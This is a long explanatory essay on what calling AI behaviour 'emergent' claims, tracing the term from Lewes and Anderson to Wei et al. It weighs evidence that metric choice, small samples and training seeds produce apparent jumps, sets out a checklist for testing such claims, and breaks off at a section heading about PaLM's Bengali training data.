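# Calling AI behaviour "emergent": what the label claims, how to check it, and how to report the finding

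## What researchers mean by "emergent"

In AI research, "emergent" is a broad term for system behaviour that nobody expected or designed. Researchers borrowed the word from philosophy and physics, where it has been used for longer and more strictly, and now apply it to arithmetic, step-by-step reasoning, deception and the conventions that groups of AI programs settle into. There is no single test for emergence. Two people can call the same behaviour emergent but mean different things, and evidence that satisfies one may be irrelevant to the other.

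A typical example comes from an explanatory article by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* uses "emergence" to describe how GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could multiply two-digit numbers although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Abilities of this sort appeared only in models with enough parameters and training data. These facts support the conclusions that small models cannot multiply and that nobody set out to teach GPT-3 multiplication. They don't settle whether the ability appeared suddenly or whether anyone could have predicted it. A reader might nevertheless take "emergent" to mean that the ability was sudden, that OpenAI did not foresee it, that the model taught itself, or, as in physics, that multiplication arises from many simple parts acting on one another.

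### Basic terms

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, billions of them in the larger models. These start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the program's predictions on huge amounts of text. Programmers specify the model's structure and the training procedure, but they don't enter facts such as that apples grow on trees. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, accordingly describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed".

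A model's scale consists of its number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Researchers count these operations in FLOPs (floating-point operations) and write the large totals in powers of ten. The three components usually rise together, though a developer can train a smaller model on more text with the same compute.

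Researchers test what a model can do with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, covers 57 subjects, including history and law. A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. One common metric gives a point only for an answer that matches the correct one exactly, while others give partial credit. Any score also needs a baseline, the comparison used to judge whether a behaviour is new. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, so a model that scores 25% has not yet shown any ability.

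Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of instructions with good responses. It changes the model's parameters, whereas prompting does not. In few-shot prompting, a user includes a few worked examples in the input text, followed by a new problem. If the model solves the problem, it has done so without being trained on that task in the ordinary sense, which is one reason people have discussed prompting and emergence together since GPT-3.

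### Lewes, Anderson and the philosophers

George Henry Lewes, an English philosopher and critic, introduced the term in 1875, in the second volume of his *Problems of Life and Mind*. He divided effects into resultants and emergents. A resultant is a sum or difference, as when two forces push in the same direction and the total push is their sum. An emergent arises when things of unlike kinds work together. In the passage circulated as *Resultants and Emergents*, Lewes observes that adding heat to heat gives more heat, but adding heat to different substances makes one expand, another melt and another crystallise.

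Lewes's definition contains an ambiguity that has stayed with the word. The Information Philosopher, a reference site, quotes him as proposing to call an effect emergent where "we cannot always trace the steps of the process" from causes to product. This criterion depends on what the investigator can trace, whereas his remark about unlike kinds describes the effect itself. An effect may differ in kind from its causes even when somebody can trace every step, and an untraceable effect may turn out to be an ordinary sum.

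Later British philosophers held the stronger view. C. D. Broad wrote in 1925 that nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of certain wholes, even in theory, from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, this view lost support soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between sciences it had treated as separate levels. Interest returned in the 1970s with the study of complex systems.

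The text from this revival that AI researchers cite is "More Is Different" (1972), by Philip Anderson, a physicist who later won the Nobel prize. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that knowing those laws does not enable anyone to reconstruct the world from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". One of his cases was superconductivity, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had every fundamental law they needed. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022), an anniversary article in which eight scientists describe emergent phenomena from their own fields, credits the essay with crystallising the idea.

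Philosophers now distinguish two versions of emergence. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of parts, with a rule that fixes how each part changes from one moment to the next. He calls a large-scale state of the system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly until the state appears. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours. The R pentomino, which starts as five live cells, grows into a large, irregular pattern, and the only way Bedau knew to find out whether it grows for ever was to run the game and watch.

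Strong emergence means that the large-scale facts do not follow from the small-scale ones even in principle. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that no amount of physical facts about a brain would let anyone deduce what seeing red is like. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and noted that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, which were by then about twenty-five years old.

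Chalmers and Bedau also disagree, less visibly, about weak emergence. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, so the label depends on the observer. Bedau rejected that dependence. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when there is no shortcut for predicting it, known or unknown, so even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to run the simulation. The two tests can give different answers, as with the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the Life grid. Chalmers offers it as a clear case of weak emergence because the rules alone would not lead anyone to expect it. But the glider repeats its shape every four steps, so anyone who has watched one cycle can say where it will be a million steps later. Its path therefore looks like a poor example by Bedau's test.

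CSET notes that strong definitions of emergence, which require behaviour to be impossible to predict even in principle, do not apply to deep learning, the family of methods behind language models. Anyone who has a model's parameters and the text it receives can compute what the model does by running it. For AI, "emergent" can therefore mean at most that nobody can predict the result without running the model, or that nobody expected it. A report that uses the word should not leave readers thinking it means anything more mysterious.

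### How the word entered AI research

Neural network researchers used the word "emergent" long before language models existed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces this use to John Hopfield, who asked in 1982 whether useful computation could arise as a collective property of many simple, equivalent neurons. Like Anderson, Hopfield meant a property of the whole that comes from interaction among the parts.

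The current meaning took shape around 2021 and 2022. CSET lists three works from 2021 that already used the word for new abilities in larger models. The most influential early statement was *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, a January 2022 blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Starting from Anderson's essay, Steinhardt used "emergence" for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale, and "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. His examples of emergence included both a sharp change, uranium reaching critical mass, and a gradual one, the division of labour in growing human populations.

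Steinhardt's AI examples included few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. He pointed out that nobody had explicitly trained the models to do this. On BLEU, a metric that compares a machine's translation with human ones, GPT-3's score on a translation task rose from 5 to 25 between models of 100 million and 400 million parameters. He concluded that people who forecast AI by extending past trends should expect those trends to break.

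Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They acknowledged that people use "emergent" informally and in many ways, and proposed a narrower sense in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Berti and colleagues call this the most used definition in the academic literature, and CSET describes the paper as the most cited on the phenomenon.

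The evidence consists of scaling curves, which plot performance against training compute. On arithmetic problems (adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit ones), the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose steeply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). For LaMDA, a Google model family, the rise came at about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). Today's systems far surpass all these models, but many people still picture this flat and then steep curve when they hear "emergent ability".

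Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it. They also gave an example of why a model's failure doesn't show that an ability will never appear. On Word in Context, a benchmark of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. PaLM, a Google model with broadly the same design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

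The one-line definition, however, is looser than the paper's own use of the term. CSET observes that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues treat both as essential. CSET illustrates the gap with basketball. Professional players have abilities that they lacked at the age of five. These abilities fit the definition exactly, but they grew out of many small improvements over many years. Wei and colleagues would not call that emergence, because they require performance to stay near chance up to a threshold and then climb well above it. This requirement makes Steinhardt's phase transition part of the meaning of emergence again.

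The inference Wei and colleagues draw with "for this reason" is also too quick. If small models lack an ability, their scores on that one test are of little use to a forecaster, but other measurements on small models might still have helped. In their discussion, Wei and colleagues add that the abilities are unpredictable in another sense, because developers did not explicitly include the tasks in the training. "Emergent" now covers four separate claims, about size, suddenness, forecasts and training. All four descend from Anderson's idea of parts in interaction, although none of the scaling curves tests that idea.

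### How mixed the usage is

CSET finds two distinct meanings of "emergent". In the older one, from the study of complex systems, a behaviour is emergent when it is hard to work out from the parts. Every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, since people design only the network's layout and training procedure, so the label doesn't distinguish one ability from another. CSET quotes Bedau's description of emergence as "the rule rather than the exception". In the newer meaning, an ability is emergent when it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. This applies to only some abilities, so evidence can count against a claim that a particular ability is emergent.

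Public statements have confused the two. The American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", but as CSET points out, no scientific definition of emergence has included models teaching themselves. The opposite error followed in 2023, after researchers at Stanford argued that all-or-nothing scoring produces many of the sudden rises. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* summarises their argument for general readers. The Science Committee of the US House of Representatives then wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the paper by Wei and colleagues. But the criticism concerned abruptness and predictability, and did not challenge the finding that large models could do three-digit addition and small ones could not.

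Berti and colleagues report that the literature has no consensus on what an emergent ability is. They list six definitions in historical order. The first three come from Lewes (whose coinage they date to 1877 instead of 1875), Anderson and Hopfield, and the fourth comes from Wei and colleagues. The fifth, which they call a tacit consensus in the media, in effect counts as emergent whatever a model learns implicitly while learning to predict the next token. The sixth comes from *Large Language Models and Emergence* by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who draw on complexity science to argue that a jump on a benchmark is not enough to show emergence unless a simpler mechanism inside the model accounts for it.

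The survey illustrates the problem by using "emergent" in several senses. Berti and colleagues select literature by Wei's definition and judge it by the Krakauer criterion. They say most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against that criterion. They also call conventions that arise in groups of AI agents "emergent", along with harmful behaviours, such as deception, that develop in training or after narrow fine-tuning. This isn't careless by the field's standards, but a reader who applies the official definition in every chapter will misread some of them, because a convention among agents is not evidence about model size.

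### Five claims under one word

Writers can avoid this problem by stating which claim they mean by "emergent". Most uses of the word in AI express one or more of the five claims in the table.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale claim | The behaviour is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. | The same test and metric on several models that differ in size and otherwise as little as possible, with the smaller ones at the level of chance. | A smaller model that shows the behaviour, for instance after better training or with a better prompt. |
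| Jump claim | The behaviour appears abruptly, not gradually, as models grow or train longer. | Many closely spaced measurements on both sides of the rise, under more than one metric. | Extra measurements, or a metric with partial credit, that turn the step into a slope. |
| Surprise claim | Nobody predicted the behaviour beforehand, or nobody could have. | For "did not": a record of what people expected before the result. For "could not": serious attempts at prediction that failed. | A dated forecast that came true. Against "could not", a method that predicts the behaviour from earlier or smaller models is enough. |
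| No-training claim | Nobody trained or instructed the model to behave this way. | A search of the training data, the fine-tuning data, the rewards used in training and the prompt. | Examples, rewards or instructions that teach or request the behaviour. |
| Interaction claim | The behaviour belongs to a group of parts or agents and comes from their interaction. | A comparison of the group with its members working alone, and with the same group after someone cuts the contact between them. | A single member that behaves the same way alone, or a group result that equals the sum of separate efforts. |

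The surprise claim has a weaker and a stronger version, and writers easily confuse the two. The weaker is the historical claim that nobody predicted the behaviour, which may be true only because nobody tried. The stronger is that nobody could have predicted it. Hardly any study can establish this, because it covers every possible method, including those not yet invented at the time.

No claim in the table entails another, and physics gives a general reason to expect this. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property by its novelty: the whole has it but the individual parts do not, as a piece of gold is shiny although a single gold atom is not. Other writers have added unpredictability, discontinuity and many other marks, but McKenzie finds that nobody has established whether any of these is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Novelty alone is too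 broad a test for AI, because almost everything passes it. Chalmers had already objected that, on such a definition, filing cabinets and packs of cards have plenty of emergent properties. The interaction claim in the table therefore also requires a comparison with the parts on their own, and a difference when contact between them stops.

Take scale and training first. In their list of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues include instruction following, which developers had produced by fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions. The fine-tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved only much larger ones, so the scale claim held, at least for that family of models. The no-training claim was plainly false: people had trained the model to follow instructions on purpose. (The scale claim did not fare well either. As Wei and colleagues themselves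 record, another team soon got the same behaviour out of smaller models with a different design.)

A jump claim need not involve scale, because a network's performance can jump during training while its size stays the same. Steinhardt describes "grokking", which Power and colleagues identified in 2021 in networks that learn small logical or mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 training steps, such a network answers every problem in its training set correctly but almost none of the problems it has not seen. Around step 100,000, its accuracy on the unseen problems suddenly starts to climb, and by a million steps it is nearly perfect.

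Behaviour can also surprise people when it develops gradually. According to CSET, researchers who made predictions in 2021 for forecasting competitions that Steinhardt ran dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their predictions for the following year were much more accurate. Steady progress will produce the same kind of error if it is faster than people assume, even without a sudden leap at a particular model size.

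A change can also be abrupt but predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Language models offer a partial example. In the Stanford work on scoring, the researchers could calculate the sudden rise in three-digit addition from a finer score that improved smoothly, so the rise was real under the original metric and also predictable from other data. The example is only partial because, as CSET stresses, the researchers devised the finer score after they knew about the rise. Berti and colleagues list several methods that aim to predict such rises in advance from small models alone. If one of these methods works for some ability, the stronger form of the surprise claim is false for that ability, even though performance still jumps under the original metric.

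## Checking whether a sudden jump comes from the scoring

The evidence for a sudden jump is a curve of scores, and the shape of that curve depends partly on the metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that models often improve steadily and that the metric makes this improvement look like a sudden jump. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea came from Schaeffer, a graduate student, who had noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how researchers measured it.

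Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics. Exact String Match gives no credit for a near miss, and Multiple Choice Grade gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

### From single tokens to whole answers

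The argument begins with a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, so a lower loss means a higher p. Researchers have found many times that average loss falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and his co-authors write this as a power law, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants, with α negative:

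loss(N) = (N/c)^α, and therefore p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

They use the power law only for illustration. Any smooth fall in loss gives a smooth rise in p.

Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the metric requires all of them to be right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

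| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong tokens drops by one at every step. The exact-match score stays near zero until p reaches 70%, then climbs quickly to about 90% at a p of 99%. Someone who tested five models with these accuracies would see a flat and then steep curve for exact match, but a straight line for the number of wrong tokens. The number of wrong tokens is roughly what Schaeffer and his co-authors call token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the correct answer.

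The curve p^10 has no jump; it stays low for a long time and then bends smoothly upward. Multiple-choice scoring does jump, because the score for each question switches from 0 to 1. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a model has some underlying score, the benchmark has a pass mark, and the published figure is the share of cases above that mark. That share can rise sharply while the underlying score rises slowly. The effect is strongest when the questions are about equally hard, since the model then passes most of them at nearly the same model size.

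Berti and colleagues quote the accuracies on three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022: 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Accuracy rises by 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, and by 64 points between the second and third. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of the accuracy, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. This per-digit rate rises by 64 points per tenfold increase between the first two models and by only 44 between the second and third, so the late jump disappears if the digits really are independent.

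Token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors admit in a footnote. They keep the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones. But the same per-token accuracy can produce very different exact-match scores. Take a model that gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers. If nine answers in ten are perfect and the tenth is entirely wrong, the exact-match score is 90%. If every answer contains exactly one wrong token, the score is 0%. The 34.9% in the table is only one of the possibilities in between. Arithmetic errors can be expected to cluster, because a model that fails to carry a one can get several digits of the same sum wrong.

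The derivation also assumes that p rises smoothly on the task in question. The evidence for smoothness comes mostly from loss averaged over huge amounts of text, and a model could abruptly learn to carry digits without changing that average much. The derivation therefore proves that scoring can produce an apparent jump, but finding out whether it did so in a particular case requires measurement.

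### Why a small test shows zero

A test with N questions cannot measure a success rate between zero and 1/N. Schaeffer and his co-authors call this limit the test's resolution and compare it to estimating a coin's chance of heads from one flip, when the only possible estimates are 0% and 100%.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with ten-token answers. A model that gets 60% of tokens right has a true exact-match rate of 0.6%, and it will score zero on this test about 55% of the time. A model that gets 50% of tokens right will score zero about 91% of the time. Both will probably be recorded as unable to do the task, although one is better. With 10,000 questions, the first would get about 60 answers right and the second about 10, and the difference would be obvious.

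If a model succeeds zero times in n attempts, its true success rate could still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A score of zero out of 100 is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3%. This also matters for the claim about scale, because an ability reported as absent in smaller models may only be too rare for the test to detect.

### The three tests

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation in three ways. They began with arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact match, accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, and performance improved steadily with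 size. Because the outputs were the same, only the scoring can explain the difference between the curves.

They also generated more test questions and went back to scoring by exact match. Now even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced. They point out that the plot with extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes steep rises look gentle. On that plot, accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. Their complaint about the axis seems fair when judging steepness, although a logarithmic axis is the right choice for showing that small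 models score above zero. The data also include no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so nobody can tell from these four points whether performance rises gradually or jumps in between.

For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, a combination counted only if it scored above 100, which is a very high threshold. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score just 8.5. But the result was nearly the same for a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand without a threshold, where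 jumps appeared under only four of the 39 metrics.

The 92% figure comes from that hand-made list, and interpreting it requires knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grading. If most do, most jumps will turn up under those metrics whatever causes them. Schaeffer and his co-authors partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task under several metrics, and the jumps did not show up under the others. They checked this directly on LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were public. The jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth.

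For the last test, the researchers tried to produce jumps on purpose. Nobody had reported sudden abilities in vision models, and Stanford HAI notes that vision researchers don't use such harsh metrics. The researchers trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff. With some cutoffs, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly. Jumps also appeared with handwritten digits and characters when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a small set correctly. These experiments are good evidence that a metric alone can create a jump, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

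### What the finer score measures

One objection is that partial credit may be worthless to the user. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank account number with one wrong digit is useless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, argues that for general capabilities people often care about the all-or-nothing metric, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict this metric from a smoother one. The plan adds that some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious metric that gives partial credit. It also suggests that hindsight may have influenced the choice of smooth metrics, since researchers picked them after seeing the jumps. Schaeffer and his co-authors concede part of this, writing that the best metric may depend on human preferences and that they know of no study on whether human judgement itself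 has a threshold.

This reply doesn't refute the scoring explanation. If only perfect answers are useful, a model can suddenly become useful even though it learned gradually, and a careful report can include both facts.

A more technical objection is that a graded score can improve without any gain in ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, illustrate this with the Brier score, where lower is better. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always puts 100% on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always puts 25% on each option gets 0.75. The second score is twice as good, even though both models give the same response to every question. A family of models could improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident,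 and only a score below 0.75 would show any ability.

Du and colleagues apply this to the LaMDA result. They suspect that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, pure guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, only the largest LaMDA model would beat it, and the smooth curves would mostly show small models getting better at guessing.

The probability of the correct option can mislead in a similar way, since the probabilities of the wrong options may rise too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability of the correct option relative to those of a few specific wrong ones. A forecaster therefore also has to know how the probability of each wrong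 option changes with scale, and a smooth loss curve is not enough to make a benchmark score predictable.

Some metrics give partial credit but still don't rise in proportion to improvements in the output. BLEU, for example, compares sequences of up to four words and multiplies the results together, so an output that shares no four-word sequence with the human translation can score zero however good its individual words are. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. The scoring could therefore also explain the steep rise in GPT-3's BLEU score that Steinhardt pointed out, which Berti and colleagues cite as a jump that appears even with partial credit.

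### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues also produced the most direct evidence that scoring alone doesn't explain some thresholds. They trained over 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by training loss instead of size. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested saved copies about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got about the same results on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

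On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese examination set called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. When Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score measured against its guessing level, the threshold did not change.

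This is strong evidence that continuous metrics don't always remove the pattern. It is weaker evidence for a jump, because the curve Du and colleagues describe is flat up to the threshold and then climbs gradually. They re-scored only the two multiple-choice examinations, not the mathematics problems. The figure of 2.2 depends on their text and how they split it into tokens, so nobody can apply it to another company's models.

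If loss determines when an ability appears, size matters mainly as one way to lower the loss, so a smaller model trained for longer can also reach the threshold.

### Luck in the training run

Almost every published scaling curve uses a single trained model at each size. But two training runs can produce models with different abilities even if they differ only in their seed, the number that determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked how much this variation contributes to the sudden jumps in scaling curves.

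Researchers trained small models on addition, using 200 seeds for each model size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, so a model could do well only if it had learned a method that works on longer numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one cluster that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a particular size. On a second task, counting, the data and settings were the same for every seed, yet plotting performance against model size gave a sharp jump for some seeds and a nearly straight line for others.

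A single run per size can mislead because the same underlying change can produce different results. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing failure followed by success, which looks like emergence. There is a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance that the larger model will appear to have lost the ability.

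Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Each model had therefore either learned the method or not, which counts against the scoring explanation. Their results also fit poorly with the usual account of emergence. The first successful runs appeared suddenly, in models with three layers (or with two attention heads per layer, a measure of width), well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone looking at a single curve would have overestimated the minimum size.

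Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the final layers of Qwen2.5, an openly available model family, 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the models with half a billion parameters split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, while the models with 1.5 billion all scored around 25% or better. The split again appeared in a continuous measure of loss. However, guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model near 0% has failed to give answers in the required form. The experiment mostly measures learning to take a multiple-choice test, and it would be rash to read the result as a sudden gain in knowledge.

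### Where the question stands

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends these results, reporting sharp rises both during training and across model sizes, even when the metric is the probability of the correct token. It also confirms the effect of seeds in Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers made an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would have by intervening on a few attention heads, the components that pick out which earlier tokens are relevant. This result is harder to explain by scoring because it ties the rise to a particular part of the network. Berti and colleagues describe another case, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found abrupt changes in how much the models memorised, depending on model size and the share of biographies. The changes remained when the measure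 was loss.

However, Berti and colleagues report that the largest survey of models, by Sun and Wang (2025), found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The survey covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. But Sun and Wang pooled models with different designs and training data, and fitted smooth curves to the results. Zhao and colleagues had shown that an average over many runs can rise gradually even when the individual runs jump. The survey is therefore poor evidence about any one family of models, although it is good evidence about the general trend across the field.

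Researchers still summarise the debate differently. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) credits Schaeffer and his co-authors with showing that apparent emergence mostly disappears under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that it is still unknown which of the others reflect a real change of mechanism. The review's position fits the evidence better. Even Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be mirages.

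The critique applies to the jump claim and to some surprise claims, but it does not show that the capability is unreal. Re-scoring does not change the models' answers, so the difference between small and large models in Wei and colleagues' definition remains. Only the stronger version of the surprise claim is in doubt, because a finer score on smaller models might have given researchers warning.

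### How to run the check

Anyone who wants to call a jump emergent, or to dismiss one as an artefact, can take the following steps.

1. Score the same outputs again with a graded metric, and choose it before looking at the new curve. Work out what pure guessing would score, and ignore any improvement that stops short of it. For multiple-choice questions, follow the wrong options as well as the correct one.

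2. Enlarge the sample until a zero is informative. To rule out a success rate of 0.1%, a model has to fail about 3,000 questions in a row. Where questions are scarce, the model can attempt each one many times. Hu and colleagues' PassUntil method does this, sampling answers until one passes, so that even very low success rates become measurable.

3. Add intermediate models, above all on either side of the rise. If new models cost too much, use saved copies from a single training run, as Du and colleagues did. The horizontal axis then shows training progress, so a jump on it says nothing directly about size.

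4. Repeat the training with different seeds and plot every run as its own point, because an average can hide two clusters. If there was only one run at each size, write that next to the curve.

5. Report all the curves, including the ones that spoil the story. Show accuracy on an ordinary axis even if a logarithmic one is also useful, and separate easy questions from hard ones, since *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that pooling them can create an apparent threshold. State how many combinations of task, metric and model family the search covered. On BIG-Bench, 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families make 88,000 combinations, and in a search of that size a few curves will jump by chance.

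## Checking whether the behaviour was trained in or prompted

Re-scoring a model's answers can change the shape of a curve, but it can't show where the behaviour came from. People who make the no-training claim about its origin may mean that the developers never set the behaviour as a goal, that the training data contain no examples of it, that no reward encouraged it, or that nothing in the prompt called for it.

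Most developers begin with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which software gives the model's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones. The prompt often includes more than what the user types. Developers usually put a system prompt before the user's text, a set of standing instructions that users may never see, and the surrounding software can add documents or descriptions of tools.

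| What the claim may mean | How to check it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | Read the training plans and find out what each dataset and reward was for. | The developer's staff. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes. |
| No examples in the data | Search the pretraining and fine-tuning data, then train a model without the examples found. | Anyone with the data and, for the second step, the money to train a model. |
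| No reward | Compare the rewards for outputs that show the behaviour and outputs that don't. | Only people with the training records. |
| No cue in the prompt or software | Change or remove instructions, examples and tools one at a time, and run the model again. | Anyone who can see and edit the whole prompt. |

The first version is the easiest to defend and the least informative. Developers state few goals for pretraining beyond predicting text, so almost everything a newly pretrained model can do counts as emergent under it.

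### The Bengali claim

The April 2023 *60 Minutes* broadcast described AI systems as teaching themselves skills and gave the example of a Google program that answered questions in Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, the correspondent claimed that nobody had trained the program to know the language and that it had "adapted on its own". James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after a little prompting it could "now translate all of Bengali". The show's Twitter post, reproduced by Futurism, called this behaviour "emergent properties".

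The program was PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. PaLM's corpus had 780 billion tokens, so even that small share would be about 200 million tokens of Bengali, if the percentage counts tokens. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

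Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson said it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions. This is a claim about stated goals, and nothing in the dispute contradicts it. A year earlier, however, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a claim about the data, telling a developers' conference that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

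### Accidental translations in PaLM's data

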